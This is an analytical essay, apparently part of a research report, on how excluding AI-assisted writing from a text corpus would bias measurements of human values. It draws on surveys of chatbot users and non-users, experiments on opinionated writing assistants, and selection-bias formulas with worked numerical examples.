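*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) summarises a study by Emily McKinley and her colleagues that compared people's personalities with their AI use. In the study, 499 students and 455 members of the public completed personality questionnaires and shared up to 90 days of Google Chrome browsing history. Visits to AI sites made up 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the public's.

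Students who visited AI sites more were slightly more likely to score high on narcissism and psychopathy. Among the public, visits to AI sites were most clearly linked to Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, though the link was modest. Students for whom AI made up more than 4% of all visits scored much higher than other students on all three traits, but this pattern was less clear among the public. Dolan doesn't give the sizes of these links.

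This agrees with the German finding that ChatGPT users cared more about power. If the pattern also holds for people who publish AI-assisted text, a human-only corpus would make the population look a little less self-interested than it is. But, like the household records, these browsing histories leave out phone apps and don't show what people typed.

*Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (Deng, Liu and Zhai, 2025) surveyed 363 students at one American university and measured five standard personality traits. More conscientious students (organised, responsible and disciplined) used generative AI less, with a correlation of −0.13. More imaginative and curious students also used it slightly less (−0.11), but only conscientiousness clearly predicted use after the researchers accounted for the other traits, year of study and first language. The five traits together explained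 an extra 3.2% of the variation in use.

First language mattered about twice as much as conscientiousness. Students who weren't native speakers of English used generative AI more, as one would expect from the studies of scientific papers.

The result for imagination seems to conflict with the German survey, in which users liked novelty more than non-users did. But imagination isn't the same as a taste for excitement, and American students differ from German adults. Also, 86% of these students used generative AI at least occasionally, and when almost everyone uses a tool, using it is a poor indicator of whether someone likes new things. A filter for human-only text might even have begun to favour imaginative writers among students, though a correlation this small would barely change a corpus.

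### How large the differences are

The gaps are hard to compare because each survey used its own scale, so the table converts them into standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A gap of 0.8 standard deviations means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 79% of the other group. For a gap of 0.2, the figure is 58%, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The results are approximate because the conversion assumes that yes-or-no answers reflect opinions that vary by degree.

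| What the survey measured | Groups compared | Result | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is an opportunity for jobs (University of Exeter) | Frequent users and non-users | 50% and 17% | 0.87 |
| AI is just another advance (Gallup) | Daily users and never-users | 71% and 35% | 0.84 |
| No religion (Amat-Lefort and colleagues) | Users for emotional support and others | 27.8% and 35.9% | 0.21 |
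| Conscientiousness (Deng and colleagues) | Heavier-using and lighter-using half of students | Correlation of −0.13 | 0.20 |
| Frequent AI use at work (Bloom and Makridis) | Democrats and Republicans | 27.8% and 22.5% | 0.16 |

The gaps in opinions about AI are at least four times as large as the others. None of the last three rows measures one of Schwartz's values directly, so the table can't show how much users and non-users differ in benevolence, for example. But it does suggest that using the 0.8 gap in opinions about AI as an estimate of the gap in general values would greatly overstate the bias.

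The bias in a corpus would also be smaller than the gap between users and non-users, because the filter keeps whatever users write themselves.

### Why people don't use chatbots

The values expressed in a corpus made up mostly of non-users' writing would depend on why those people don't use AI. People who have never felt the need for a chatbot could have much the same values as users, while those who refuse on principle probably feel strongly about issues such as honesty, artists' rights or the environment.

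Gottfried and colleagues asked American non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots. Six in ten said a lack of interest was a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. Moral objections weren't on the list, so a person who thinks chatbots steal from writers may have answered "lack of interest" because no other option fit better.

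For *Youth Perspectives on Generative AI and Its Use in Health Care*, Schaaff, Bains and colleagues (2025) texted open-ended questions to Americans aged 14 to 24 in March 2024. Of the 619 who gave usable answers, 145 had not used generative AI. Among these non-users, 31.7% mentioned a lack of need or interest, 20.7% ethical concerns and 12.4% concerns about authenticity.

Ethical refusal was less common than lack of interest, but far from rare. Its share is based on only 30 people, so the true figure could be from about 14% to 27%.

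Filtering could make this small group much more prominent. The 30 people with ethical objections were about 5% of respondents. If a corpus kept only the 145 non-users' writing, the objectors would be 21% of its authors. If it kept all the non-users' writing and half of the users', and everyone wrote equally often, the objectors would supply about 8% of the text. Their views on AI would be over-represented, and so would any wider values behind those views. Weighting by age wouldn't correct this, since the objectors and the users in this survey are the same age.

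These proportions may not hold for older people. Ruth, the retiree who writes to her local newspaper, might never have thought about whether chatbots are ethical. If older non-users mostly lack interest and younger ones more often object, the young people who remain in a human-only corpus would be less typical of their age group than the older people are of theirs. We can't tell whether this is the case from Pew's list of reasons, and Schaaff and Bains's survey has no older respondents.

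Privacy is harder to classify. A person who won't share their thoughts with a company might value independence, which Schwartz would count as self-direction, or safety, which he would count as security. Their refusal might also come from a recent experience, such as having their bank details stolen.

People's reasons for using AI can also have little to do with their values. One respondent in the text-message survey said they are disabled and use AI to help draft emails. A filter that removed such emails would remove some writing by people who need help to write, whatever their values.

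### Non-users missing from the surveys

Online surveys often include too few non-users to compare with users. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans through the paid-survey website Prolific in August and September 2025. They requested a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. In the sample, 897 people used at least one generative AI tool and 63 used none.

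As many as 85% of the participants in Li and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT, while a Pew survey earlier that year found that 34% of US adults had ever used it. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high share in their sample. They had advertised the survey as being about generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it, and Prolific's members tend to know more about technology than the general public.

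With only 63 non-users, a difference in average values would have to reach about 0.26 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is larger than any of the gaps in religion, party or conscientiousness above. With 480 users and 480 non-users, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations would be enough.

A larger sample from the same website would solve only part of the problem. Non-users who sign up to answer online questionnaires for money, and then choose one about AI, aren't typical of non-users in general. Matching the sample on age and sex doesn't help, because the older people on such a site are also unusually comfortable online. The measured gap between users and non-users is therefore likely to be too small, since the non-users who differ most from users never took part.

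Probability samples do much better. Pew's 2026 survey included about 2,500 people who didn't use chatbots. If a similar survey added Schwartz's questions, it could detect a difference in values of less than 0.1 standard deviations and compare users and non-users of the same age and education. It would also need to ask people whether they publish what they write and whether they use AI to draft it.

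The German survey left out people who never go online by design, though nearly all of them must be non-users of ChatGPT. Many are presumably old, and they may care more about tradition than non-users who are online. If so, leaving them out could hide part of a difference in tradition between users and non-users, but probably not a large part. Suppose 10% of adults are offline, 15% use ChatGPT and the other 75% are online without using it. If the offline group scored half a standard deviation higher on tradition than the online non-users, including them would raise the non-users' average by only 0.06 standard deviations.

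Nearly all of Pew's respondents answered online, so most Americans who don't use chatbots evidently use the internet, and people offline are a poor model for them. These non-users include newspaper columnists, literature students and novelists, who may write a great deal in public. People offline add nothing to a collection of web pages, filtered or not. They matter for a corpus that includes printed letters, parish newsletters or supervised essays on paper, where they could add views that no online survey has recorded.

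## Studies of survey respondents and writers who get help from AI

Researchers who ask open-ended questions in online surveys now find that chatbots wrote some of the answers, and many researchers delete those answers. They are filtering for human-only text on a small scale. This is easier to study than the filtering of web pages, because survey researchers usually know the gender, political party and education of the people whose answers they delete.

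### Whose answers would disappear

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people on the paid-survey website Prolific whether they used chatbots to help answer open-ended questions, and 34% said they did. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article by Zulkey (2024) for Stanford's business school, reports that about 800 people took part. About a quarter used AI sometimes and fewer than a tenth used it very often. The researchers had promised that admitting AI use wouldn't affect anyone's chances of joining later studies.

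Most users therefore probably still write many answers themselves. Suppose 25% of participants get help with one answer in four, and another 9% get help with three in four. Deleting the assisted answers would remove 13% of all answers, and just over half of the deleted answers would come from the 9%. Deleting every answer from anyone who admits to using AI would remove 34%.

Some groups were more likely than others to report getting help from AI. The last column compares these differences with those in the American surveys of general chatbot use and of AI use at work.

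| Trait | More likely to use AI for answers | Gain share if assisted answers go | Same pattern in general use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | College-educated people | People without a degree | Yes |
| Gender | Men | Women | Yes, for daily use |
| Party | Republicans | Democrats and independents | No, Democrats use AI slightly more at work |
| Race | Black participants | Everyone else | Barely (49% of Black and 46% of White adults use chatbots) |
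| Time on Prolific | Newer members | Long-standing members | No comparable figure |

The people left after deletion would fit the usual picture of non-users in having less education, but in little else. Zulkey doesn't mention age among the differences, although her list isn't complete. (Zhu and Molnar, who also recruited through Prolific, found only a weak link between age and chatbot use.) The remaining people would also be familiar with technology. In the whole sample, 40% had taken at least seven online surveys in the previous 24 hours, and deletion would remove a larger share of the site's newcomers than of its long-standing members.

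Zulkey gives the direction of these differences but not their size. If, for example, half the participants had degrees, and 40% of graduates used AI compared with 28% of the others, deleting all AI users' answers would lower graduates' share from 50% to about 45%. Xu also warns that the patterns may change as the technology spreads and people join or leave the site.

As in other surveys, some people may hide their use of AI, so a group that sees nothing wrong with getting help might seem to use it more, compared with other groups, than it really does.

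Zhang and colleagues, a separate team at the University of Tulsa, tested ways of detecting AI-written survey answers, and their results offer a rough check on the total. GPT-3.5 flagged 31% of answers in three surveys from 2023 and 2024, compared with the 6% it had wrongly flagged in surveys from 2021. If it caught every AI-written answer and still wrongly flagged 6% of human-written ones, about 26% of the recent answers were AI-written. It flagged 49% of answers in a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where answers were very short, but only 18% and 25% in two surveys on Prolific. The same correction gives about 16% for the Prolific surveys, which is plausible if a third of the site's members use AI and most of them do so only sometimes.

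### Why people refuse, and why others don't

Participants who never used AI for surveys tended to cite concerns about authenticity and validity. Xu told Zulkey that many of their answers "had this moral inflection", describing the use of a chatbot as cheating or as a disservice to the research.

This differs from Pew's finding that most American non-users of chatbots aren't interested in them, perhaps because the setting is different. People who answer surveys for money sit at a computer, get paid per task and could finish sooner with a chatbot's help, so lack of interest alone is less likely to keep them from using one. Those who still write their own answers may be unusually principled. If so, deleting AI-assisted answers would raise the sample's average honesty or rule-following, even if it didn't change the mix of ages and political parties.

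The most common reason respondents gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also used it when they found the instructions unclear. Filtering out AI-assisted text would therefore remove some people because they struggle to put their opinions into words, even though they may hold those opinions as firmly as anyone else.

Preventing AI use in a survey does less damage than deleting answers written with AI, because people who would have used a chatbot stay in the data in their own words. According to Zulkey, asking participants not to use AI can reduce its use, and some survey software lets them record a spoken answer instead. Compilers of public text can't prevent AI use, because the text already exists when they find it.

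### How researchers filter in practice

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Of those 44, 25 excluded such answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis and 6 kept them without special treatment. (Some did more than one of these.)

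Researchers mostly made these decisions by eye. Twenty-eight of the 44 named an AI-like style as a sign of AI use, and 19 named answers that were too fluent or generic, while only 5 used a detector. A person who naturally writes smooth, impersonal prose could have an answer excluded this way. They could also be shut out of later studies, because 17 of the 44 blocked the workers they suspected.

Even this survey contained AI-assisted answers. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of it.

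### What a chatbot's answers leave out

The second part of the study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero suggests that assisted answers express different views from unassisted ones, so researchers may not be able to simply keep them. The team compared answers generated by language models with human answers from three studies that used high-quality samples and predate ChatGPT's release.

The human answers were more concrete and more emotional, and they contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models' answers were more neutral, more positive and more like one another, particularly in answers to sensitive questions about social groups.

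Keeping AI-written answers in a survey would make a population look more tolerant than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents would insult the opposing party if they wrote for themselves. If 30 of the 100, who are as hostile as the rest on average, instead used a chatbot that never insults anyone, only 14 answers would contain an insult. Xu gives the example of a workplace survey about diversity, in which bland answers could convince managers that discrimination isn't a problem.

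Uniform answers also make groups look more alike. If two groups differ by 10 points on some value, and 30% of each group submits the same middling answer from a chatbot, the measured difference falls to 7 points. A researcher who saw the gap shrink between 2022 and 2026 could wrongly conclude that the groups' views had converged.

Republicans on Prolific were more likely to report getting help from AI, so both keeping and deleting assisted answers can misrepresent them. Keeping the answers may make Republicans seem milder towards Democrats than they are. Deleting the answers leaves fewer Republicans in the data, and only those who didn't want a chatbot's help.

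The comparison probably overstates the effect of ordinary help, since the models wrote their answers without a participant's opinion to start from. Xu worries less about a chatbot sharpening an idea someone already has than about it supplying a description of what people in general think. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a chatbot changed readers' impressions less when it had the writer's full paragraph, which supports that distinction.

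### Suggestions that make writers sound alike

AI help can make people's writing more alike even when they type much of it themselves. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an early experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited through Prolific. They all wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants in each group, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o, up to ten words at a time, which they could accept or ignore.

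Without AI, Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48, on a scale where identical texts score 1. With AI, the average was 0.54, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Indians who used AI wrote more like unassisted Americans (by 0.22 standard deviations), and Americans who used it wrote more like unassisted Indians, but by less (0.12). These figures compare thousands of pairs of texts, but only 118 people wrote the texts, so the figures are less certain than they would be if the pairs were independent.

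The emails, which Agarwal and colleagues included to bring out underlying cultural values, lost the most national distinctiveness. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 83% of unassisted emails but only 60% of assisted ones. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since the assistant reduced errors about equally for writers in both countries.

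The essays on Diwali show how AI help could affect a score for tradition. Indians who wrote without AI often described religious rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their families. Those who used AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, as one might for any holiday. A program that scores texts for values would probably rate the assisted essays lower on tradition, although the writers may worship as they did before.

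Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is evidence only about text, because they didn't set out to test whether the writers themselves had changed. Participants completed a short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire after writing, but the researchers used it to check that the two nationalities differed in their values, and found differences on eight of the ten.

Newer models still reduce differences between writers. In a 2026 experiment with British writers, Röttger and colleagues used assistants from three companies and gave none of them an opinion to promote. Readers judged the AI-assisted paragraphs to be more alike than those the same people wrote alone on 22 of the 29 measures. Assistance changed readers' judgments most for the writers who came across weakest without it. It raised the apparent confidence of the least confident-sounding writers by 18 points out of 100, but that of the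 most confident-sounding by only 3.

Readers also took the assisted writers to be richer, better educated and much more likely to be native English speakers. This makes it harder to keep assisted texts and correct the balance of authors afterwards. A compiler who guesses authors' education from their wording will count some writers without degrees as graduates.

### From the text to the writer

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large experiment to measure changes in both people's writing and their opinions, since writing can change without opinions changing. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans on Prolific to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that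 it is bad.

Independent judges labelled every sentence. Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue the assistant's side, and the opinions in their posts moved towards that side by about 0.5 standard deviations. Haste explains part of this, since the effect was larger among people who finished quickly, but it was still 0.34 standard deviations among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

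Later in the same session, the researchers asked participants what they thought of social media. Among people whose assistant had praised it, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. The writers' attitudes therefore shifted roughly two-fifths as much as their text, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable. Researchers would greatly exaggerate the change in opinion if they judged it by the assisted posts, and would miss it if they deleted those posts.

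The researchers asked about participants' earlier opinions only after the writing task, so they can't reliably tell who changed their mind. The comparison between groups doesn't depend on those answers, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

A follow-up found a similar effect on more divisive questions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments that Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his team published in 2026. Over 2,500 participants in total wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw one-sided suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. If the standard deviation of the answers is 1 to 1.5 points, as it often is on five-point scales, the shift is about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

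The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. They typed every word themselves, so even a perfect filter for AI text would keep their essays. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position. That would make a shift towards it harder to detect, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

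In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions to them. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after accounting for the suggested text that people had accepted. In the interviews, writers described reading a suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, then deciding whether they agreed with it. They felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

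These results need independent confirmation. Naaman is an author of all three studies of one-sided assistants, and the 2023 experiment and *Reactive Writers* use the same topic and models from the GPT-3 family. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants take sides, and an ordinary assistant that argues for neither side might change people's attitudes much less. Opinions about social media are also very different from values such as benevolence, which people probably give up less easily. Opinions about the death penalty are closer to values because they often rest on them.

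### When a filter hides a real change

If chatbots do change what people value, the people who have changed are part of the current population. A corpus that excludes chatbot users' writing would leave out the people whose values changed most.

Suppose everyone in a population of 1,000 scored 50 for tradition in 2022. Since then, 400 of them have started using chatbots, which has permanently lowered their scores to 45, while the other 600 still score 50. The population average is now 48, but a researcher who measured only non-users' writing would get 50 and conclude that the average had not changed.

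A filter that removes texts instead of people does a little better. Tomas, the student who drafts his blog with a chatbot, still types his own football comments, so those stay in the corpus. If chatbot users' unassisted writing makes up a fifth of the corpus when it should make up two-fifths, the average is 49. Weighting their writing up to two-fifths gives the correct average of 48, but only if the researcher knows which authors use chatbots and those authors express the same values in their unassisted writing as they hold overall.

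### Whether AI-influenced values should count

One could object that a value picked up from a chatbot isn't really the person's own, and that a measure of human values should leave it out. Naaman calls the influence in his experiments "the subtlest of manipulations", and most participants didn't notice it. In the 2026 study, about three-quarters of participants considered the one-sided suggestions reasonable and balanced. In the 2023 study, only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

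The scale of the influence strengthens the objection. A persuasive neighbour affects a few people, and another neighbour may argue the opposite, but one company's model can push millions of people the same way. Consulting people's values can also become circular, as in the loop that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes. If earlier AI systems helped form those values, developers are partly consulting their own products.

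The usual reply is that outside influences such as parents, schools, churches and television shape everyone's values, often without people noticing. Pollsters don't exclude people who watch a lot of television. If an unnoticed outside influence were enough to disqualify a value, few values would be left to measure.

That reply is right about influence in general, but it doesn't settle what to do about deception. A better test might be whether people would keep a value after learning how they acquired it. The closest evidence is mixed. When Röttger and colleagues asked writers why they preferred the assisted paragraph to their own, about half said that it better expressed their opinion. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, those warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme edited the text no more often than those who saw no warning, and preferred it about as often.

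This could be informed consent. But writers in the main experiment had rated the acceptability of AI making their political views seem more extreme at only 35 out of 100. They may have tolerated an effect they disliked because they wanted the clearer prose. The warning was also general, so it didn't tell writers whether the views in their own paragraph had shifted. A disclaimer didn't protect people in the 2026 study of one-sided suggestions either, which could also mean that they accepted the influence or that they couldn't resist it.

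The objection is strongest against changes that don't last. Someone who leans towards the assistant's side a few minutes after using it may have forgotten the matter by the next day. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the shift in reported values disappeared by the next task. Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes within the same session, so their result can't show a lasting change in anyone's views. Such brief shifts shouldn't count as new values. A change that lasts for months and affects how someone votes or brings up a child is much harder to exclude from an account of what people now value.

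The risk of circularity is a reason to use the results cautiously, but it doesn't justify leaving AI users out of the measurement. A researcher could report the values of users and non-users separately and let developers decide how much weight to give each. Developers who wanted to discount the influence of AI would need to know how far users' values had shifted, which they can't learn from a corpus that excludes users.

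Even someone who accepts the objection has little reason to rely on a filter for human-only text, because the filter checks how people wrote a text, not how they came by their values. It would remove Tomas's blog if he used a chatbot only to turn his notes into paragraphs, even if he had held the same views since before he first used one. It would keep a letter that Ruth, the retired letter-writer, wrote to her newspaper without help, even if a chatbot's case against the death penalty had changed her mind.

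## Calculating how far exclusion shifts a measured value

A short formula gives the size of selection bias from how unevenly a filter removes different people's writing and how much those people differ in the measured value.

### The covariance formula

Give every author a value score, v, and a keep rate, k, and assume that they all write the same amount and express the same score in every text. The true mean is the plain average of the scores, E[v], where E stands for "average of". In the filtered corpus each author counts in proportion to k, so the mean of what remains is E[kv] / E[k]. Subtracting the true mean gives the shift:

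kept mean − true mean = (E[kv] − E[k] × E[v]) / E[k] = Cov(k, v) / E[k]

The covariance Cov(k, v) measures whether keep rates and scores rise and fall together. It is positive if people with high scores keep more of their texts, negative if they keep fewer, and zero if keep rates and scores are uncorrelated.

The numbers in this example are assumed. Ruth, the retired letter-writer, scores 70 for tradition. Hana, the civil servant whose department bars chatbots, scores 50, and Tomas, the student who drafts his blog with a chatbot, scores 30. Each writes ten texts, and the filter keeps all ten of Ruth's, six of Hana's and four of Tomas's. The mean score is 50 across all 30 texts and 56 across the 20 that remain, a shift of 6 points. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance between score and keep rate is 4, and dividing it by the average keep rate of two-thirds gives 6.

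If the filter kept half as many texts from each of them, the mean would still be 56, because the covariance and the average keep rate would both halve.

Survey statisticians use this formula for people who don't take part. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) applies it to online surveys that anyone can choose to answer, replacing the keep rate with each person's chance of answering. This version is approximate because luck also affects who answers. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact version for the people who end up in the data.

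With only two groups, such as users and non-users of chatbots, the formula becomes simpler. Call the users' share of the texts p before filtering and q afterwards, and call the two groups' mean scores U and N. The mean is pU + (1 − p)N before filtering and qU + (1 − q)N afterwards, so:

kept mean − true mean = (q − p) × (U − N)

The shift is the change in the users' share multiplied by the difference between the groups' means. This holds only if the texts that remain from each group are typical of that group.

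The two-group form works for any pair of groups. In the invented example with 100 texts by older people and 100 by younger people, removing AI-assisted texts left 95 by older people and 70 by younger people, while requiring a typing log or supervision left only 2 and 14. If the older people score 10 points higher on tradition, the first rule raises their share from 50% to 57.6% and the average score by 0.8 points. The second lowers their share to 12.5% and the average score by 3.8 points.

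A filter can also create a false trend. Bethlehem discusses the case in which one group is missing completely, as people without internet access are from a web survey. The error is then the missing group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between its mean and everyone else's. According to Gottfried and colleagues' figures, a filter that removed everything written by ChatGPT users would have excluded 18% of American adults in 2023 and 44% in 2026. If we assume that users scored 10 points higher than non-users in both years, the filtered score would be 1.8 points too low in 2023 and 4.4 points too low in 2026. A researcher would see a fall of 2.6 points even if nobody's values had changed.

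### How much older the authors become

Estimating the age imbalance requires each age group's rate of ChatGPT use, which Pew measured in 2026, and its share of the adult population. The shares in the table are assumed round numbers close to official figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025) puts people aged 65 and over at 18.0% of the population and children at 21.5%, so the older group is 22.9% of adults. According to Bowling Green State University's *Demographic Variation by Age Among U.S. Adults Aged 50+, 2024*, people aged 50–64 were also 18% of the population, or about 23% of adults, so the assumed 24% is about one percentage point too high. Moving that point to the 30–49 group changes the oldest group's share below by about 0.1 percentage points.

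The last two columns assume that everyone writes the same amount.

| Age | Share of adults (assumed) | Use ChatGPT | Share of corpus if half of users' text goes (assumed) | Share of corpus if all users' text goes (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 61% | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 55% | 30.6% | 26.3% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 37% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 19% | 26.6% | 33.0% |

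Of every 100 adults, about 56.4 don't use ChatGPT, and about 18.6 of those non-users are 65 or over. This oldest group makes up 23% of adults but would supply a third of a corpus that excluded all text by users. If the filter removed half of users' text, the group's share would be about 27%, only four points more than its share of the population.

The amount of older users' text that the filter removes has little effect on the result, because few older people use chatbots. Older Italians who used chatbots were less likely than younger users to create content with them, so the filter might remove a smaller share of their text. If it removed half the text of users under 50 but only a tenth of the text of users over 50 (both assumed), the oldest group's share would be 27.0% instead of 26.6%.

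Even the larger imbalance shifts a value score only slightly. If 40% of the youngest group endorse tradition, 45% of the next, 50% of the next and 60% of the oldest, whether or not they use ChatGPT, the true figure for all adults is 48.7%. Removing all users' text raises it to 50.6%, and removing half raises it to 49.4%. The error is at most two points, despite a 20-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups, because the mix of ages behind the text is mostly unchanged.

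The assumption that everyone writes the same amount is probably the least realistic one. If people over 65 publish less than other adults, the skew towards them shrinks and can reverse. The next table shows their share of the corpus at different assumed levels of output.

| Output per person aged 65 and over, compared with younger adults (assumed) | No filter | Half of users' text removed | All users' text removed |
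|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 23.0% | 26.6% | 33.0% |
| Three-quarters | 18.3% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Half | 13.0% | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| A quarter | 6.9% | 8.3% | 11.0% |

Filtering raises older people's share of the text in every row. But in the bottom two rows, that share stays below their 23% of the population, even if the filter removes everything by ChatGPT users. With that filter, the two shares would be equal if older people wrote about 61% as much per person as younger adults. If the filter removed only half of users' text, older people would need to write about 82% as much.

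Below those points, filtering partly corrects an existing imbalance. If older people write three-quarters as much as others, removing half of AI users' text brings older people's share to 21.4%, closer to their true share than the 18.3% in the unfiltered corpus. The most realistic row depends on the kind of text. Letters to a local newspaper might belong in the top row and posts on a gaming forum in the bottom one.

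### Selection bias against contamination bias

Meng's formula holds only if the recorded scores can be trusted. AI help breaks that condition when it changes what a text expresses, so contamination bias needs a term of its own. If c is the amount by which AI help changes a text's score (zero for an unassisted text), the total error is:

Cov(k, v) / E[k] + E[kc] / E[k]

The first term is selection bias, and the second is contamination bias, the average distortion among the texts that remain. Keeping every text makes the first term zero because all keep rates are equal. Removing every AI-assisted text makes the second term zero.

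Suppose there are 2,000 texts, half by users and half by non-users, and that 60% of users and 50% of non-users endorse some value. The true figure is then 55%. Suppose also that the filter keeps 40% of users' texts and 95% of non-users' texts, losing the other 5% as false positives. That leaves 400 texts by users, 240 of which endorse the value, and 950 by non-users, 475 of which do. In total, 715 of the 1,350 remaining texts endorse it, or 53.0%.

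The two-group form gives the same answer. The users' share of the texts falls by 20.4 points, from 50% to 29.6%, and multiplying that fall by the 10-point gap gives an error of 2.0 points. The false positives reduce the error slightly because they all come from the group that the filter favours. Without them the result would be 52.9%.

If the researcher instead keeps all 2,000 texts, the 600 that users wrote with AI make up 30% of the sample. If AI help raises endorsement in those texts by 8 points, the measured figure is 57.4%, an error of 2.4 points. Filtering is slightly more accurate here, but keeping every text would be more accurate if AI help raised endorsement by less than 6.8 points. That threshold depends on how much endorsement differs between users and non-users.

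| Gap between users and non-users (assumed) | Error after filtering | AI effect above which filtering helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 5 points | 1.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 points | 2.0 points | 6.8 points |
| 20 points | 4.1 points | 13.6 points |

A more general rule applies if the filter makes no mistakes, only users produce AI-assisted text, and everyone writes the same amount. If p is the users' share of authors and a is the assisted share of texts, filtering gives a smaller error than not filtering when the AI effect exceeds the gap between users and non-users multiplied by (1 − p) / (1 − a). Since a can't be larger than p, that fraction is never more than 1, so filtering always helps if AI changes the texts by more than the whole gap. If half the authors are users, filtering always hurts when AI changes the texts by less than half the gap. Between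 half the gap and the whole gap, the result depends on how much text is assisted.

The total amount of AI text therefore matters less than one might expect. As it increases, an unfiltered corpus becomes more contaminated, but a filter also removes more of users' writing, so both errors grow.

The assumed figures are not extreme. A gap between 60% and 50% is about 0.25 standard deviations, a little more than the measured gaps in religion and conscientiousness. The assumed AI effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the shift that deliberately one-sided assistants caused in people's written opinions. If ordinary chatbots changed expressed values as much as those assistants changed opinions, filtering would clearly help, but their effect may be smaller. A proper comparison needs the gap and the AI effect for the same value.

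In the example, filtering makes the score too low and keeping everything makes it too high, so the true value lies between 53.0% and 57.4%. For tradition, the errors might be reversed. Filtering could raise the score by favouring older authors, whereas AI help seems to lower it, as when Indians with an assistant wrote less about the rituals of Diwali.

If AI help lowered endorsement by 8 points instead, the unfiltered score would be 52.6% and the filtered one 53.0%. A researcher who compared them might trust both because they are so close, but both would be at least two points too low.

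A poor filter can, by luck, give a more accurate score than a good one. Suppose it misses 120 of the 600 assisted texts and AI help raises endorsement by 8 points. The score after filtering is then 54.2%, which is closer to the true value than the 53.0% from a filter that catches every assisted text. The missed texts restore some of the AI users' views to the sample, and the distortion from AI help happens to move the score toward the true value.

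### Why a larger corpus doesn't help

Collecting more text reduces random error but leaves both biases unchanged. If the filtered corpus contained 1.35 million texts instead of 1,350, the usual margin of error would be less than 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be off by 2 points. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for the way larger datasets make people more confident in wrong answers.

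Meng splits selection bias into three factors: the correlation between a person's value and whether they appear in the data, the proportion of the population that is missing, and how much the value varies between people. In the example, the correlation is only about −0.06. Even so, if 600 people chosen at random each wrote one text without help, their average would typically be about as accurate as the million-text corpus's average.

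In a large study of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

A researcher who doesn't know what the removed texts said can put only wide limits on the error. In the 2,000-text example, 650 texts are missing, so the true figure would be 36% if none of them endorsed the value and 68% if all of them did.

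Bethlehem gives an upper limit on the error, in standard deviations, that depends only on the average chance of taking part. The limit was 0.65 for a typical official Dutch survey with a response rate of about 70%. It was 8.6 for a web survey that 170,000 Dutch people chose to answer, because they were little more than 1% of adults. For a filter that keeps 165 of 200 texts, the limit is about 0.46, and for one that keeps 16 it is 3.4. Real errors are probably far smaller, but the limit allows a much larger error when a compiler demands a typing log.

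### What weighting can repair

To weight a corpus, a researcher divides each group's share of the population by its share of the corpus and counts the group's texts that many times. In the age example with all users' text removed, each remaining text by someone under 30 would count 1.45 times (20% divided by 13.8%), and each text by someone 65 or over would count 0.70 times. The tradition score would fall from 50.6% to the true 48.7%. Weighting corrects the whole error here because the example assumes that users and non-users of the same age have the same values.

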